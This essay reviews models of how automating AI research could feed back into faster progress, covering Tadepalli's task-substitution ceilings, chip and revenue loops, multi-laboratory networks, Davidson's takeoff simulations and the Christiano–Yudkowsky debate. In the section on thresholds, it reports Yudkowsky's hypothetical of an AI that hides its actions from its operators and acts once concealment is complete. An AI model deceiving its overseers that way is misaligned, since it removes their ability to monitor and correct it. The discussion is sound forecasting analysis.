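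Data from inside a laboratory also fit the method badly. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. If METR's tasks were typical of AI research, Tadepalli's curve would put about 88% of research hours within that model's reach. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for which staff sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. The headline figure was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

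Leading a piece of work demands more than succeeding at METR's tasks half the time, and those tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks. A constant gap between performance on tests and in practice wouldn't affect Tadepalli's estimate, because he uses only growth rates. But if the gap widens as work gets longer and messier, the human-only share is shrinking more slowly than he assumes.

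The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments and training. Tadepalli describes the model as a theory of AI labour alone. Counting experiment compute among the growing research inputs would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.8.

### Held back, then released

With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research capacity rises slowly at first and then very steeply as more tasks are automated. At σ = 0.61 the exponent 1/(1 − σ) is about 2.56, so automating half of the tasks could raise research capacity about 6-fold, automating 90% about 370-fold, and automating 99% about 130,000-fold.

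These figures are far above Amdahl's 2, 10 and 100 because the tasks can partly replace one another. At 50% automation, all the researchers move to the remaining half of the tasks, which doubles the effort on each. A further factor of three comes from unlimited AI output, which makes up for some of what people can't supply. For instance, a laboratory might test every version of an idea because nobody has time to judge which is best.

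If AI takes over one percentage point of the tasks each year, the ceiling rises by about 3% in the year automation goes from 10% to 11%. It rises by 5% in the year from 50% to 51%, by 31% from 90% to 91%, and almost sixfold from 98% to 99%.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu described the same pattern for the whole economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), answering the objection that some tasks will be so hard to automate that growth will never become explosive. They argue that if tasks are complements, the last ones automated are worth far more than the first, so even a steady pace of automation brings slow growth followed by extremely fast growth. The harder it is for one task to replace another, the later the fast growth arrives.

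In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the American economy, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has since 1950. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last human tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that harm could come sooner than the benefits, because producing something requires every link in the chain, while someone using AI to attack the financial system has to break only one.

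The surge at the end depends on AI automating the same number of percentage points of tasks each year, but the last few points may each take longer. In Tadepalli's model, AI removes the same fraction of the remaining human work each year. At his best estimates, software progress alone removes about 69% of it a year, and the human ceiling rises about 20-fold every year from the start. The ceiling seems to explode at the end when plotted against the share of tasks automated, but its growth over time is a steady exponential.

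### When AI labour is scarce

A laboratory needs enough AI labour to reach the human ceiling, and its capacity can never exceed *L* + *X*. The table gives research capacity at σ = 0.61 as a multiple of what the people could do alone. An "AI worker" means AI labour equal to one researcher's.

| AI workers per human researcher | 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
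| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

With ten AI workers per person, the surge between 90% and 99% disappears. Letting AI do more kinds of task adds nothing once capability passes *X*/(*L* + *X*), because every researcher, human or artificial, is already fully occupied. That threshold is 91% with ten AI workers per person and 99% with a hundred. Above it, AI labour is spread so thinly that people go back to helping with tasks that AI can do.

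The loop's gain also changes as AI becomes able to do more tasks. At Tadepalli's best estimates, and with 100 AI workers per person, it is about 3.2 when AI can do half the tasks, 1.6 at 90% and 1.06 at 99%. Automating another task is very valuable while people are the bottleneck, but once AI labour is the bottleneck, only efficiency helps, and the gain settles near 1.07. With one AI worker per person, the gain is only 0.54. So human-only tasks can produce a strong acceleration, but the acceleration weakens as AI labour runs short.

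AI labour might be abundant for a long time. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researcher-equivalents at OpenAI would give a laboratory with 2,000 researchers about 10,000 AI workers per researcher, enough to preserve most of the surge up to 90% automation. But that would use all of the company's computing power, leaving none for customers, training or experiments. A shortage of experiments would flatten the surge even with plenty of AI labour. If σ between labour and experiment compute were 0.7, as in manufacturing, the table's 5.9-, 315- and 7,800-fold increases would speed research up only about 2, 4 and 5 times. Most of the speed-up would then come early, before the last tasks were automated.

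### Lambert's "lossy" loop

Nathan Lambert expects people to remain the bottleneck. He predicted on Interconnects in March 2026 that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research, and he expects a year or more of rapid progress before friction slows it.

Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a small model's error rate, but the best researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. In post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable product, he thinks over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During his doctorate, people were excited about AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, but he says it never changed his job.

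In Tadepalli's terms, Lambert expects the human-only share to shrink slowly or to stop shrinking. An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* partly fits his view. Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

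Anthropic also tested research judgement directly, by asking Claude models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the human's 51% of the time, and that of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. The comparison with people means little, because using only moments when people had gone wrong favours the AI. The improvement between models is evidence against a fixed limit on judgement, though it is weaker evidence about choosing a research programme that takes months to produce results.

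Lambert's second reason is that extra agents soon stop helping. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four of them, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to try the same things. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this kind of limit into a growth model, where useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing their work and combining the results.

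Most growth models, including Tadepalli's, assume that doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell thinks this can't stay true at every scale. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual conclusions still hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they fall far enough behind, growth speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating. Automation may also bring a large one-time gain, because AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share every experiment log. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time to find when extra agents stop helping.

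Lambert also argues that people will keep deciding who gets computing power worth billions of dollars, which he calls a small but permanent source of friction. A permanent human share prevents a lasting runaway but still allows a large speed-up. If 5% of research tasks stayed with people for good, unlimited AI labour could still raise research capacity 20-fold at σ = 0 and about 2,200-fold at σ = 0.61. For progress to look linear, the frictions would have to be much larger, or a shortage of experiments would have to cause most of the slowdown.

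Anthropic makes the opposite mistake when it argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well. It reasons that people could spend their time on the few per cent of work that sets direction while Claude did the rest. That would make research much faster, but if people's share of the work stopped shrinking, the speed-up would level off instead of compounding.

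Lambert and Anthropic also disagree about where progress comes from. Anthropic notes that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. Lambert agrees that AI will be extremely good at this work, but doubts that it will find the new paradigms he thinks are needed for the next big steps. If he is right, progress could speed up for a few years and then be limited again by how quickly people find new paradigms.

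Tadepalli's calibration can't settle this, because it assumes the human-only share will keep falling as past time horizons suggest, which Lambert doubts. Rating the same list of research tasks every few months would show whether the share is still falling and which tasks are left. Anthropic has such a list, but according to Tadepalli it has published only the totals.

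## Can several feedback loops, each too weak alone, run away together?

The calculations so far mostly describe one laboratory working alone on a fixed stock of chips. But better AI also helps engineers design better chips, and it earns money that pays for more hardware and research. Progress in one loop may therefore ease a shortage that holds back another.

### Better chips for better software

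AI already helps design chips. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that AI is cutting chip design time from 18–24 months to under a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, from design to the factory. Nvidia uses AI agents to speed up its design work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026). *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes a planned model that will operate chip-design software.

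AI is still far from doing all the work of chip design. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent scored only 16.6% on a difficult new test. But a rough calculation shows that even a small contribution to chip research could matter.

Suppose that *r* for software is 1.2, counting all research inputs, and that compute has two thirds of the weight in research. If chips stay fixed, the software loop has a gain of 0.4. Suppose also that AI does 5% of chip research, and that *r* for hardware is 7, Davidson's historical estimate. A 1% increase in AI labour then eventually makes chips 0.35% better. The table shows how much further improvement each kind of improvement produces in the next round.

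| Improvement | Further improvement in software | Further improvement in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software 1% better | 0.4% | 0.35% |
| Chips 1% better | 1.2% | 0.35% |

Neither loop could sustain itself alone. But better chips can run both more experiments and more automated researchers, which relieves the bottleneck that held the software loop's gain at 0.4. A 1% improvement in software grows to 1.67% through its own loop and makes chips 0.58% better. The chip loop raises that to 0.90%, which improves software by a further 1.08%. Because this is more than the initial 1%, the two loops together run away, though only just.

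In general, two loops with gains $G_1$ and $G_2$ below one run away together if

$$\frac{t_{12}\,t_{21}}{(1-G_1)(1-G_2)} > 1,$$

where $t_{12}$ and $t_{21}$ are the transfers between them in each direction. In the example this comes to 0.42/0.39. The example assumes that the laboratory keeps replacing its old chips with better ones, and that the other 95% of chip research never becomes a bottleneck.

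### A network of research fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, research gets harder in every field, but progress in one field can make research in others more productive. In the *technological loop*, better software and chips provide more AI labour for research on both. In the *economic loop*, AI raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in research and computing power.

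Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues state this condition using a matrix like the table above, whose entries show how strongly each input speeds up the accumulation of every other. The matrix's largest eigenvalue must exceed one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the improvements grow in each round once their proportions stop changing. It is about 1.02 in the software and chip example.

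Davidson and colleagues need only three kinds of information to check whether their model's condition for explosive growth is met: labour's share of income, how fast research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks AI does in each sector. Returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

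They also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, using recent trends in AI progress. The simulated economy reached a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite in the model, within six years. Getting there is harder than the 5% suggests, because the model starts with software research already fully automated and assumes that human tasks never hold the rest back.

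That second assumption sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, to one. A thousandfold increase in AI labour on 5% of the tasks then raises total output by 41%, and a millionfold increase doubles it. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli used for AI research, unlimited AI labour on the same tasks could add only 14% to what people could do alone. So outside software, automating a fixed 5% of tasks would soon stop adding much.

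Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but they find that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, as Tadepalli found for a single laboratory. The six-year result is therefore more useful as evidence that loops can reinforce one another than as a forecast of when they will.

The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in their review of research on AI and growth. Fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

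### Money as a feedback loop

The economic loop can also run inside one company. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening, and that it could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy.

Let *G* be the gain of the software loop. Let *m* be the percentage by which a company's chip budget rises when its effective training compute rises by 1%, and let *c* be the weight of compute in research. Leaving out data, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

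$$G + m + rcm > 1.$$

The second term comes from buying larger training runs, and the third from buying more experiments and automated researchers.

The figures they collect allow a rough estimate of *m*. Each year, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled, training compute has grown four- to fivefold, and software efficiency has grown about threefold. Effective compute has therefore grown about 13.5-fold a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, and chip budgets rise in proportion to revenue, *m* is ln 3/ln 13.5, or about 0.42. The total is then 0.6 + 0.42 + 0.28 = 1.3 if *G* is 0.6, as in their calibration, *r* is one and *c* is two thirds.

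If better models caused only half of the revenue growth, the total would be 0.95. Nobody has measured how much of the growth came from better models and how much from customers slowly adopting models that already existed, so the calculation doesn't establish whether the combined gain is above one. It does show that the combined gain could be above one even if the software loop's gain is well below one.

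The estimate is more reliable for one company than for the whole industry. A single company can double its order for chips without much effect on the price. If every company does so while chip factories are full, part of the extra money goes to higher prices, and *m* falls.

Laboratories also spend more of investors' money than of their own revenue. This can speed up the loop, because investors pay for chips before the models trained on them have earned anything. But it makes the loop less dependable, since investors can lose confidence while the technology is still improving.

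### Gain across several laboratories

Improvements spread between laboratories through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev represents this with a matrix in which the diagonal entries are each laboratory's own gain and the other entries are how much each laboratory gains from improvements made at another. For a version without delays, he proves that the network as a whole amplifies improvements if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one.

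Two laboratories might each have a gain of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's. If both start with an improvement of size 1, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 a round later, and 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of gains. The table shows what happens if only laboratory A starts with an improvement.

| Round | Lead at A | Lead at B | Total | Lead at A without transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
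| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 | 0.03 |

A's lead shrinks for two rounds before B's contributions start to rebuild it. Someone who measured only A's own loop would find a gain of 0.7 and conclude that A was well below the threshold, which is true of A alone but not of the pair.

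Transfers raise the largest eigenvalue only if they run both ways. If B learned from A but A learned nothing from B, the largest eigenvalue would stay at 0.7, however much B learned. With transfers of 0.4 one way and 0.2 the other, it would be 0.98.

Estimates of *r* that compare progress across the whole field with the field's research effort already include what laboratories learn from one another, so adding these transfers would count them twice. It would be reasonable to add them to a gain measured inside one laboratory if the measurement left out ideas from elsewhere.

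Burtsev also simulated three networks, using the same capability scale as before. In the closed network, laboratories share little, and the leading laboratory starts with a gain of exactly one. In the open network, every laboratory has a gain below one, but they share a great deal. In the third, rival blocs put in more effort but exchange ideas slowly and unevenly.

| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to first AGI | Years from first AGI to first ASI |
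|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open network goes from AGI to ASI fastest, despite having the least research effort. But Burtsev chose all the transfers, delays and levels of effort, and he changed several of them at once. So the comparison shows that sharing can matter more than effort, but not whether it does among real laboratories.

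### Slow loops and the date of the crossing

Even if the combined gain is above one, progress can speed up only as fast as improvements travel round the loops. A new algorithm can reach every chip in a laboratory within days, but a new chip design has to be manufactured and installed. Additional chips may also need new factories, data centres and power supplies, which take years to build.

Suppose a software loop has a delay of half a year, and an outer loop through chips and investment has a gain of 0.4 and a delay of three years. If waiting is the only limit, Burtsev's equation gives the following results for a small lead as the software loop gets stronger:

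| Gain of the software loop | Software loop alone | With the outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | halves in 0.7 years | stays the same |
| 0.8 | halves in 1.6 years | doubles in 4.7 years |
| 0.9 | halves in 3.3 years | doubles in 3.0 years |
| 1.0 | stays the same | doubles in 2.1 years |
| 1.1 | doubles in 3.6 years | doubles in 1.6 years |

The combined system crosses unity gain while the software loop's own gain is still 0.6. At first, leads grow so slowly that the outer loop barely seems to matter. When the software loop's gain later passes one, leads are already growing, and their growth rate rises without a jump. The outer loop therefore makes the crossing earlier and more gradual.

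Computing capacity can grow faster than these delays suggest, because existing factories can make more AI chips while new ones are under construction. But much of the recent growth came from rising investment, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power and capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could limit further expansion.

Physical limits can also delay the use of better AI without weakening the software loop. Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that capacity grows about 28% a year. If the world already had twice the capacity AGI needs when AGI arrived, building enough for ASI would take almost 16 years. In his mildly self-amplifying run, the software would be ready in about 12 years. If capacity kept growing at the recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, the hardware would take little more than three years, so the delay depends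 heavily on how long that growth lasts.

The date of the crossing also depends on what we count. A laboratory can be below unity gain while the industry is above it, and software research alone can be below it while software, chips and investment together are above it.

Having many loops can make a runaway harder to stop. Suppose six laboratories each have a gain of 0.7 from their own work and 0.1 from each of the other five, which gives the network a gain of 1.2. If one stops work, the rest still have a gain of 1.1. Three have to stop before the gain falls below one. If the supply of new chips stopped, all six would weaken at once, but they could go on improving their software on the chips they already had.

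## Will weaker AI have sped up research before it is fully automated?

All of these loops start while AI still does only part of the research. If they speed up research a great deal before it is fully automated, full automation will change less, because laboratories will already be moving fast. This idea is the basis of Paul Christiano's case for *continuous takeoff*, the view that AI's impact rises without a jump, though perhaps very fast.

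Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) starts from the point that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself. Before anyone has an AI that transforms research, then, someone will have a slightly less capable one. It would have nearly as large an effect, so people will already be using it, and they will have used a weaker one before that. Christiano also argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform the world.

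World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling, or growth of 19% a year, before the first one-year doubling, which needs 100%. In effect, growth must spend a few years between 3% and 100%. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives some reason to expect this, because growth in its simulated economy can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

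Even a slow takeoff would be fast. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, a four-year doubling is followed by one of two years and one of one year, and all the rest fit into a single further year. In an online debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano described the same pattern for AI research. Once AI has made the whole field twice as fast, it may take only six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. That curve has no jump, but it goes vertical within a year. Christiano also wasn't certain that takeoff would be continuous, and gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

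He does expect a bend in the curve around when AI's contribution to research matches people's. Suppose people contribute a steady amount and AI's contribution doubles every year. When AI goes from an eighth of the human contribution to a quarter, total output rises by 11%. When it goes from equal to double, the total rises by 50%, and when it goes from eight times to sixteen times, by 89%. The bend takes several years because AI's contribution doubles yearly, and would take weeks if it doubled weekly. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI is improving when its contribution matches people's.

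### Parts that do nothing until complete

Yudkowsky denies that having most of a technology's parts gives most of its effect. Before the Flyer, the Wright brothers built gliders, not powered aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to existing technology but still broke the trend of progress in computer Go. An AI system might likewise fail until someone adds one missing technique.

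Christiano accepts that this happens all the time to individual projects. He doubts that it happens to the best system in a crowded field, where researchers have already made the large gains that were easy. On his account, AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field in which individual programmers had set the standard, and even then the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He made the same point again when he, Cotra and Yudkowsky later discussed how chess programs had improved over time.

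Yudkowsky answers that a trillion dollars of AI spending could miss the approach that matters most. The world spent heavily on military research before the first atomic pile and on vehicles before the first aeroplane, but little of that money went to the designs that mattered. Christiano's argument depends on how investment grows, and he says his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if a field that had spent $100 billion on research in its whole history then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

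Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between chimpanzees and people. He estimates that chimps have at least 95% of the brain technology that people have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimps for building technology, whereas engineers will try to make even early AI useful. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small genetic change still brought competence in a huge range of new subjects, so there are designs where a small change has that effect, and someone could stumble on one.

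*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* turns this into a thought experiment about breeding monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much steadier progress than our ancestors made, while the post's author leans slightly the other way. Unlike chimps, language models became useful long before they could do a researcher's whole job. That supports Christiano's view that useful, weaker AI comes before full automation, but it doesn't rule out a later discovery of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

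#### How often technologies jump

History provides rough evidence that large jumps in technological progress are possible. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each brought more progress than the previous trend would have brought in a century. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the main page of the same project, counts 53 more events that were smaller or less certain.

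Discontinuities are probably rarer than these numbers suggest. As *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out, the project began with cases that people had proposed because they looked discontinuous. That post examined 50 technologies and found 12 with big discontinuities. It guesses that about four of the 12, or 8% of all 50, would meet Grace's standard, and adds that even this may be too high. Christiano's argument depends on a narrower figure, the rate of jumps in fields where many well-funded teams were already competing, which a count across all technologies doesn't provide.

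### Thresholds in what an ability can do

An ability can also rise smoothly while its consequences change abruptly. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that could hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators would wait, while one that could hide everything would act. He applies the same idea to self-improvement. When Christiano wrote that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it, Yudkowsky objected that a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 in a nuclear chain reaction gives a hugely different result from one of 1.001.

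The concealment example is about what an AI chooses to do, and research could speed up steadily both before and after that threshold. The example is more a reason to expect a sudden disaster than a sudden change in the pace of progress.

The neutron example is directly relevant to research, but as with Fermi's pile, feedback loops with gains above and below one take time to diverge. Christiano adds that if some system could run away in a day, an earlier one could have run away in a month, and would have done so first.

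Yudkowsky's better point is that Christiano's premise doesn't specify how long before the great system the mediocre one arrives. The premise is true whether the gap is five years or five days. To estimate the gap, we need to know how fast AI improves between the two systems, which Davidson later tried to estimate.

### An economy that is slow to adopt

Weaker AI could also be very capable and still change little, because people don't or can't use it. Yudkowsky says that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and that trials and permissions take up the rest of the time, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. He can imagine a company developing technology that could make a true self-driving car, but that ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He therefore expects world output to stay close to its trend until the world ends, without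 ever doubling in four years.

Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would reject better factories, robots, solar panels and chips. But even if Yudkowsky is right about the economy, that would show only that world output is a poor measure of AI's abilities. A commenter in a discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly distinguishes a slow takeoff with economic consequences from one without them.

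The research loop depends on whether laboratories use their own models, which they can do without a regulator's approval. Christiano proposed a more suitable milestone, the point at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper, such as a journal editor, always held total output down. Christiano replied that he meant total output with all the real bottlenecks included, and that he would have been wrong if it never doubled.

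He also conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or couldn't, and then one day began using it, because unused ability would have built up in the meantime. Laboratories have shown no such reluctance so far. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. This fits Christiano's 2021 forecast that poor coding assistants would gradually improve and greatly speed up coding. Yudkowsky made no prediction either way, saying he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's coding model Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

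### From 20% of tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating a task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Some of the inputs to his forecasts are now out of date.

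He divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective training compute the 100% system needs than the 20% system. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a much shorter distance, about 100 times.

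Davidson simulated spending, chips and software together to estimate the speed of the transition. In his best-guess scenario, going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them took about 12 years if people did all the research, and about five if AI helped.

Weaker AI speeds up research by automating some of its tasks. Automating 20% of research tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 2, automating 50% by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64, depending on how much AI labour is available. The upper figures match Tadepalli's formula for the human ceiling when σ is two thirds. Faster research then improves chips and software, a larger economy funds larger training runs, and the next models automate more tasks.

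Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. These are the median doubling times as full automation approaches:

| Years before full automation | Software doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

A year before AI can do everything, software is already improving about 14 times as fast as it was nine years earlier, because of both AI help and higher spending. Most of that increase comes in the last two years.

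If growth changes steadily between the dates in the last column, world output rises by about 85% in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. That is short of a doubling, so the model narrowly counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, even though it has no jumps. Davidson warns that the output figures are too high, because the model leaves out delays in deployment. Still, the test evidently measures speed more than continuity. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

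After adjusting for what the model omits, Davidson gave his own probabilities:

| Chance that the gap is shorter | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 20 years | 25 years |

Davidson expects a longer gap for research because he thinks research tasks may be easier to automate. AI would then reach 20% of them earlier, when progress is still slower.

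The model assumes that AI improves continuously as its inputs grow, so we can't use these numbers to settle the argument about jumps. Davidson separately estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at once. He raised his probability of a gap under a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because of possible jumps.

Updating Davidson's old inputs mostly points towards a shorter gap. He assumed that, without extra investment or AI help, software for training advanced AI doubles in efficiency every two and a half years, and he called this conservative. Even the lower estimates cited earlier, of about 2.5-fold a year, imply a doubling every nine months. He also assumed that full automation would take an enormous training run, which put its median date at 2043. If full automation is closer than that, there is less time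 between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it. When he reran the simulations with a training requirement about 100,000 times smaller, the median gap fell from 2.9 years to 1.7.

### Does an early speed-up rule out a break?

Early help from weaker AI makes the final step smaller. Suppose full automation would make research 15 times as fast as people could manage alone. If weaker AI has already made it three times as fast, full automation would speed it up only by a further factor of five.

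Weaker AI also uses up easy discoveries. With Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.25 for β, four extra doublings of software halve the pace a given workforce can achieve. If early AI brought those four doublings forward, full automation would raise the pace from 1.5 times its original level to 7.5 times. Without early AI, full automation would raise it from the original level to 15 times that level.

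Handing a single task to a machine need not cause a jump either. Jones and Tonetti show that when automation is continuous, a firm automates a task once a machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would.

AI may not meet that condition. A model can be useless at a task until better training makes it competent, and by then running it may cost far less than a researcher's time. In Davidson's simulations, a shortage of computing power to run AI rarely delays automation. If tasks are automated this way, each one causes a small jump in research speed, and the overall speedup looks smooth only if there are many tasks and AI becomes competent at them at different times.

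None of this keeps the gain below one. In a simple example, the number of people and the stock of chips are fixed, and AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency and adds directly to human labour. A 1% improvement in software then raises total effort by 1% times AI's share of that effort, so the gain is *r* times that share. The table uses *r* = 1.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. The progress multiplier is the speed of progress with AI help divided by the speed without it.

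| AI workers per person | AI's share of effort | Gain | Progress multiplier | Growth rate of software (lowest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.30 | 1.1 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.50 | 1.3 | 115 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 103 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.20 | 2.6 | 103 |
| 8 | 89% | 1.33 | 3.7 | 111 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.41 | 5.5 | 123 |

When the gain reaches one, progress is nearly twice as fast as it would be without AI, and its speed does not jump. Progress is also at its slowest then, because research has been getting harder faster than AI's help has been growing. After that it accelerates, even without more people or chips. Real laboratories keep adding both, which would hide the slowdown.

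In this example, AI has to multiply research effort by *r*/(*r* − 1) before the gain reaches one. That is twofold if *r* is 2, threefold if it is 1.5, and elevenfold if it is 1.1. So if returns are only just good enough for a crossing, we should expect a large speed-up before it, and that speed-up is no evidence that the crossing won't happen. If *r* is 3, the gain would reach one when AI had raised effort by only half, and people would get much less warning, as Yudkowsky expects. All of these figures assume that AI labour simply adds to human labour, so they would change if the two were complements.

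The gain also jumps with each new model, by an amount that depends on how much the model improves on the last one. If one new model took a laboratory from one AI worker per person to eight, the gain would jump straight from 0.75 to 1.33. Christiano grants that the size of these jumps depends on fairly arbitrary decisions about when to release a model.

### What researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether the effect would feed back on itself, whether they expected an intelligence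 explosion, which milestones would reveal one, and what companies and governments should do.

Seventeen described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that handle parts of a project, and then to systems that run whole research cycles. Beyond that point, most of those at frontier companies saw a clear route through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and one company researcher spoke of a "quantum leap".

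Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two of these fifteen thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

Two researchers at frontier companies nearly restated the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. One complained that people treat self-improvement as if it were absent today and someone would one day get it working, when to him it seemed "much more gradual". The other believed in a "bootstrapping level". He said a model must be able to judge its own answers, and once it can, human time will no longer limit progress.

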